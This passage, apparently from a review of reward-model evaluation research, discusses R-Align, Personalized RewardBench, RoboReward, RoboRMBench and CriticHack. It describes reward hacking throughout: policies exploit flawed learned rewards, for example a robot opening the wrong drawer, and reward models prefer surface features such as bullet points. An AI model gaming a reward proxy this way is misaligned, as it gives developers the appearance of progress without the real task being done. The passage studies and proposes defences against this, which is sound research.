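In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found two generative reward models that scored almost the same on standard tests. Generative reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. The table gives each model's percentage of correct choices on three tests and the percentage of those correct choices that had unsound reasons.

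| Test | Qwen3-14B: correct | RRM-32B: correct | Qwen3-14B: unsound reasons | RRM-32B: unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Lai and colleagues split RewardBench 2 into pairs, so these percentages are not comparable with those of Malik and colleagues. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. Weak optimisation cannot explain the collapse, because the policy was getting better at what RRM-32B rewarded.

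In one of their examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice, while the other gives a cold explanation of anxiety. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its output gives that answer's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to add bullet points without becoming more helpful. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm is a similar case.

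To detect this, Lai and colleagues count a choice only if it is correct and its reasons match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, this fidelity score is 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across the reward models they tested, the fidelity score correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

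RRM-32B accounts for much of that difference. The correlation calculated from the other six reward models is 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts better, but accuracy is also useful. Accuracy's main failure was not identifying RRM-32B as a very bad reward model, which is a serious problem for anyone who chooses that model.

Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give sound reasons. Ordinary training on correct choices raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When training gave credit only for correct choices with sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%. The policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 on the outside tests, compared with 59.4 using the ordinary reward model and 53.9 before any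 reinforcement learning. The gains were mostly in conversation, where one score rose from 72.8 to 92.6, while a mathematics score fell from 67.6 to 67.2.

The fidelity score may be biased because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro itself had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on all three tests. Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human annotators, but the score may still partly measure similarity to Gemini. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its choice.

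### Rewards for individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two generally good answers, only one of which meets the user's criteria. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject area. The same model scored 98% to 99% when given the user's criteria, so the pairs are not ambiguous.

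Ma and colleagues tested how well their personalisation benchmark predicts policy quality by comparing six reward models, using best-of-16 selection and PPO with a small language model. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.09 and 0.14 for earlier personalisation tests. They conclude that their benchmark is a much better predictor than those tests, but the improvement is weak evidence of predictive power. A random ordering of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

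The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, averaged 54% on the benchmark but came second out of six with both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. The confidence intervals Ma and colleagues report for each model's accuracy are narrow because there are many test pairs, but that doesn't make a correlation across six models more reliable.

PPO also made some policies worse. In the arts and entertainment category, the policy trained with InternLM2-20B scored 0.007 on users' criteria, down from 0.123 before training. The policy may have exploited the learned reward, which was easier because Ma and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting policy to zero. The training may also have become unstable. Tracking the learned reward during training would help distinguish these explanations.

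### Scoring videos of robots

A robot reward model takes a video and an instruction and estimates how well the robot carried out the instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each recording has a score, checked by people, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the checked ones. Among 22 models, Lee and colleagues' own RoboReward 8B had the smallest error, 0.665. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model specialised for robotics, had an error of 0.906.

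Most public robot recordings show successes, so a reward model learns little about failure from them. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures by pairing successful videos with different instructions or cutting the videos short. Without these examples, their smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error hardly changed on RoboArena, a subset with naturally occurring failures on one type of robot, so testing only on that subset would have missed the increase.

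In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on unseen recordings and the success of policies trained with it. The reward models were the untrained base model and several checkpoints from its training. This is good evidence that improving a given reward model helps train better policies, but weaker evidence that the benchmark can rank models from different developers.

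They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks and measured success over 20 trials:

| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The human judgements serve as the true-reward control, so reward error could plausibly explain the lower success rates with the learned rewards. The control is imperfect because the human reward was either success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. The 10-percentage-point gap on the drawer task is also a difference of only two trials.

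### The same video with different words

A reward model should give a video the same score whether the instruction is to put a radish in a bowl or to make sure the radish ends up in the bowl. In September, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,390 robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. It counted a contradiction if a model gave the same video a score of 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another. The table shows how often this happened when paraphrases used synonyms and when they switched between describing an action and describing its result. The error column is for synonyms.

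| Reward model | Average error | Contradictions: synonyms | Contradictions: action or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.01 | 59.3% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.04 | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.32 | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.26 | 3.4% | 11.4% |

The three general-purpose models have almost the same average error but very different rates of contradiction. Some of these rates sound worse than they are, because a single inconsistent paraphrase is enough to count as a contradiction. If a video has nine paraphrases, which is about the average, and each has a 10% chance of reversal, the chance of at least one reversal is 61%.

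Jeung and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several recordings. Among models with similar average error, those with fewer contradictions chose recordings with more real progress. The contradictions can therefore affect selection, but their effect on a trained policy may depend on the instructions used. Training a policy with one fixed wording avoids the contradictions, although the developer may have picked a wording that the reward model scores inaccurately.

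Consistency does not guarantee a good reward. If a model ignored the instruction, its scores would always be consistent, but it would give the same score for opening the right drawer and the wrong one.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

In October 2026, *CriticHack* showed that this kind of mistake can grow while a policy appears to improve. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and opening the upper drawer instead counts as a wrong-object failure. The reward model, Robometer, receives eight frames of each attempt and estimates the probability of success. The true reward is the simulator's measure of task completion. The study includes policies that had already trained on learned rewards, but the results below are from a starting policy that had trained only on demonstrations, so earlier reward training cannot explain them.

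| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| True reward | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer with the repair described below | 31.3% | 16.0% |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up only 17% of the starting policy's failures, and Robometer ranked successes above other failures about 91% of the time.

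Training made successes and wrong-drawer failures more common because both scored above average. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts together. The remaining failures, in which the robot usually made little progress, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. As in the language-model example, the best policy under a penalised objective multiplies the probability of each attempt by $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$. With light optimisation, this makes any outcome that scores above the overall average more common and the low-scoring failures less common.

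A rough calculation gives a similar result to the experiment. If every attempt receives the average score for its type, and $\lambda$ is set to 0.5 for illustration, the formula multiplies successes by 3.6, wrong-drawer failures by 3.4 and other failures by 1.4. After rescaling, the three types make up 30%, 23% and 47% of attempts. The measured figures after Robometer training were 27%, 25% and 48%.

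This can happen even when the reward model does not rank the wrong drawer above the right one. If the model does give wrong-object failures the highest scores, stronger optimisation can lower the success rate by turning successes into failures. *CriticHack* also reports this drop, in a simpler setup where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that determined its movements.

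The trained policies' Robometer scores also suggest that Robometer's reward is faulty. Training on Robometer raised the average score by 0.137, while training on the true reward raised it by only 0.062. Robometer therefore gives higher average scores to the policies that open the wrong drawer more often.

### A check before training

The average scores needed for this explanation come from the starting policy, so a developer can check them before any reinforcement learning. The developer runs the policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training is likely to make those failures more common. This check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

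Deciding which attempts a given failure would replace requires some knowledge of the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other outcome. A second task has the robot stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks would mainly replace correct ones. In one arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55, so the check predicted more decoy stacks. Training with Robometer raised the decoy-stacking rate from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no increase, and the rate fell from 18% to zero.

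The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the predictions were made before training. But the researchers already knew which mistake to look for, so a reward model could pass and still encourage another failure that nobody had thought to label.

The repair removes the score that an attempt earns by moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its original position and renders the video frames again. If the robot opened the upper drawer when it was the wrong one, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start. Robometer scores these frames instead. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes kept a score of 0.61.

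With this change, training increased success about as much as training on the true reward did, and it barely increased wrong-drawer failures. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, it raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated decoy stacks. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the reset must be responsible. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever another object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

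The differences also appeared when the researchers ran the trained policies on a real robot. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2%, and the policies trained with the repair in 10.8%. But all the training took place in simulation. The developer of a robot that learns only in the real world would need a different repair, because there is no simulator to put the objects back.

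### Why the predictions disagree

The correlations below come from very different experiments, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Predictor | Reward models | Predicted result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | 113 | Best-of-16 quality | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | 7 | Policy after reinforcement learning | 0.38 |
| Fidelity on the same pairs | 7 | Policy after reinforcement learning | 0.92 |
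| Personalized RewardBench accuracy | 6 | Best-of-16 quality | 0.26 (ranks) |
| Personalized RewardBench accuracy | 6 | Policy after PPO | 0.37 (ranks) |
| Accuracy on robot recordings | Checkpoints of one model | Policy in simulation | 0.83 |

The 0.26 for personalised answers may be due to the choice of reward models, since five of the six had similar accuracy and the sixth was an outlier. Ma and colleagues also used a strong language model to write the benchmark's answers and a much weaker one as the policy. A reward model that compares the strong model's answers well may be less reliable on the weak model's. Best-of-N selection should be easier to predict than reinforcement learning, because it involves no training and searches only a few answers, but this does not explain the 0.26.

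The robot results conflict more directly. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on fixed recordings is a good guide to the quality of the resulting policy, and RoboReward 8B had the best accuracy on their benchmark. It was also among the most consistent models in Jeung and colleagues' test. Yet in *CriticHack*, training with its rewards nearly doubled wrong-drawer failures, because it gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. A model can have a low average error and still make a large error on one type of behaviour, as with Mirage. Lee and colleagues report only success rates for their real-robot tests, and these cannot show whether one kind of failure became more common.

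The more successful predictions of reinforcement learning outcomes tend to use information that ordinary accuracy leaves out. Razin and colleagues combine accuracy with the gaps in score between a policy's own answers, and Lai and colleagues examine the reasons for each choice. In one group of robot experiments, the later increase in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with their average score relative to all attempts, but only 0.10 with how well the reward model separated them from successes.

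None of these studies tests all the proposed predictors on the same reward models. The 17 that Malik and colleagues used for PPO would be a good starting point, since their benchmark scores did not predict the effect of lineage. An experimenter could score the starting policy's answers with each reward model, record the accuracy, the variance and the average score for each type of mistake, and see which of these predicts the trained policy's behavior.
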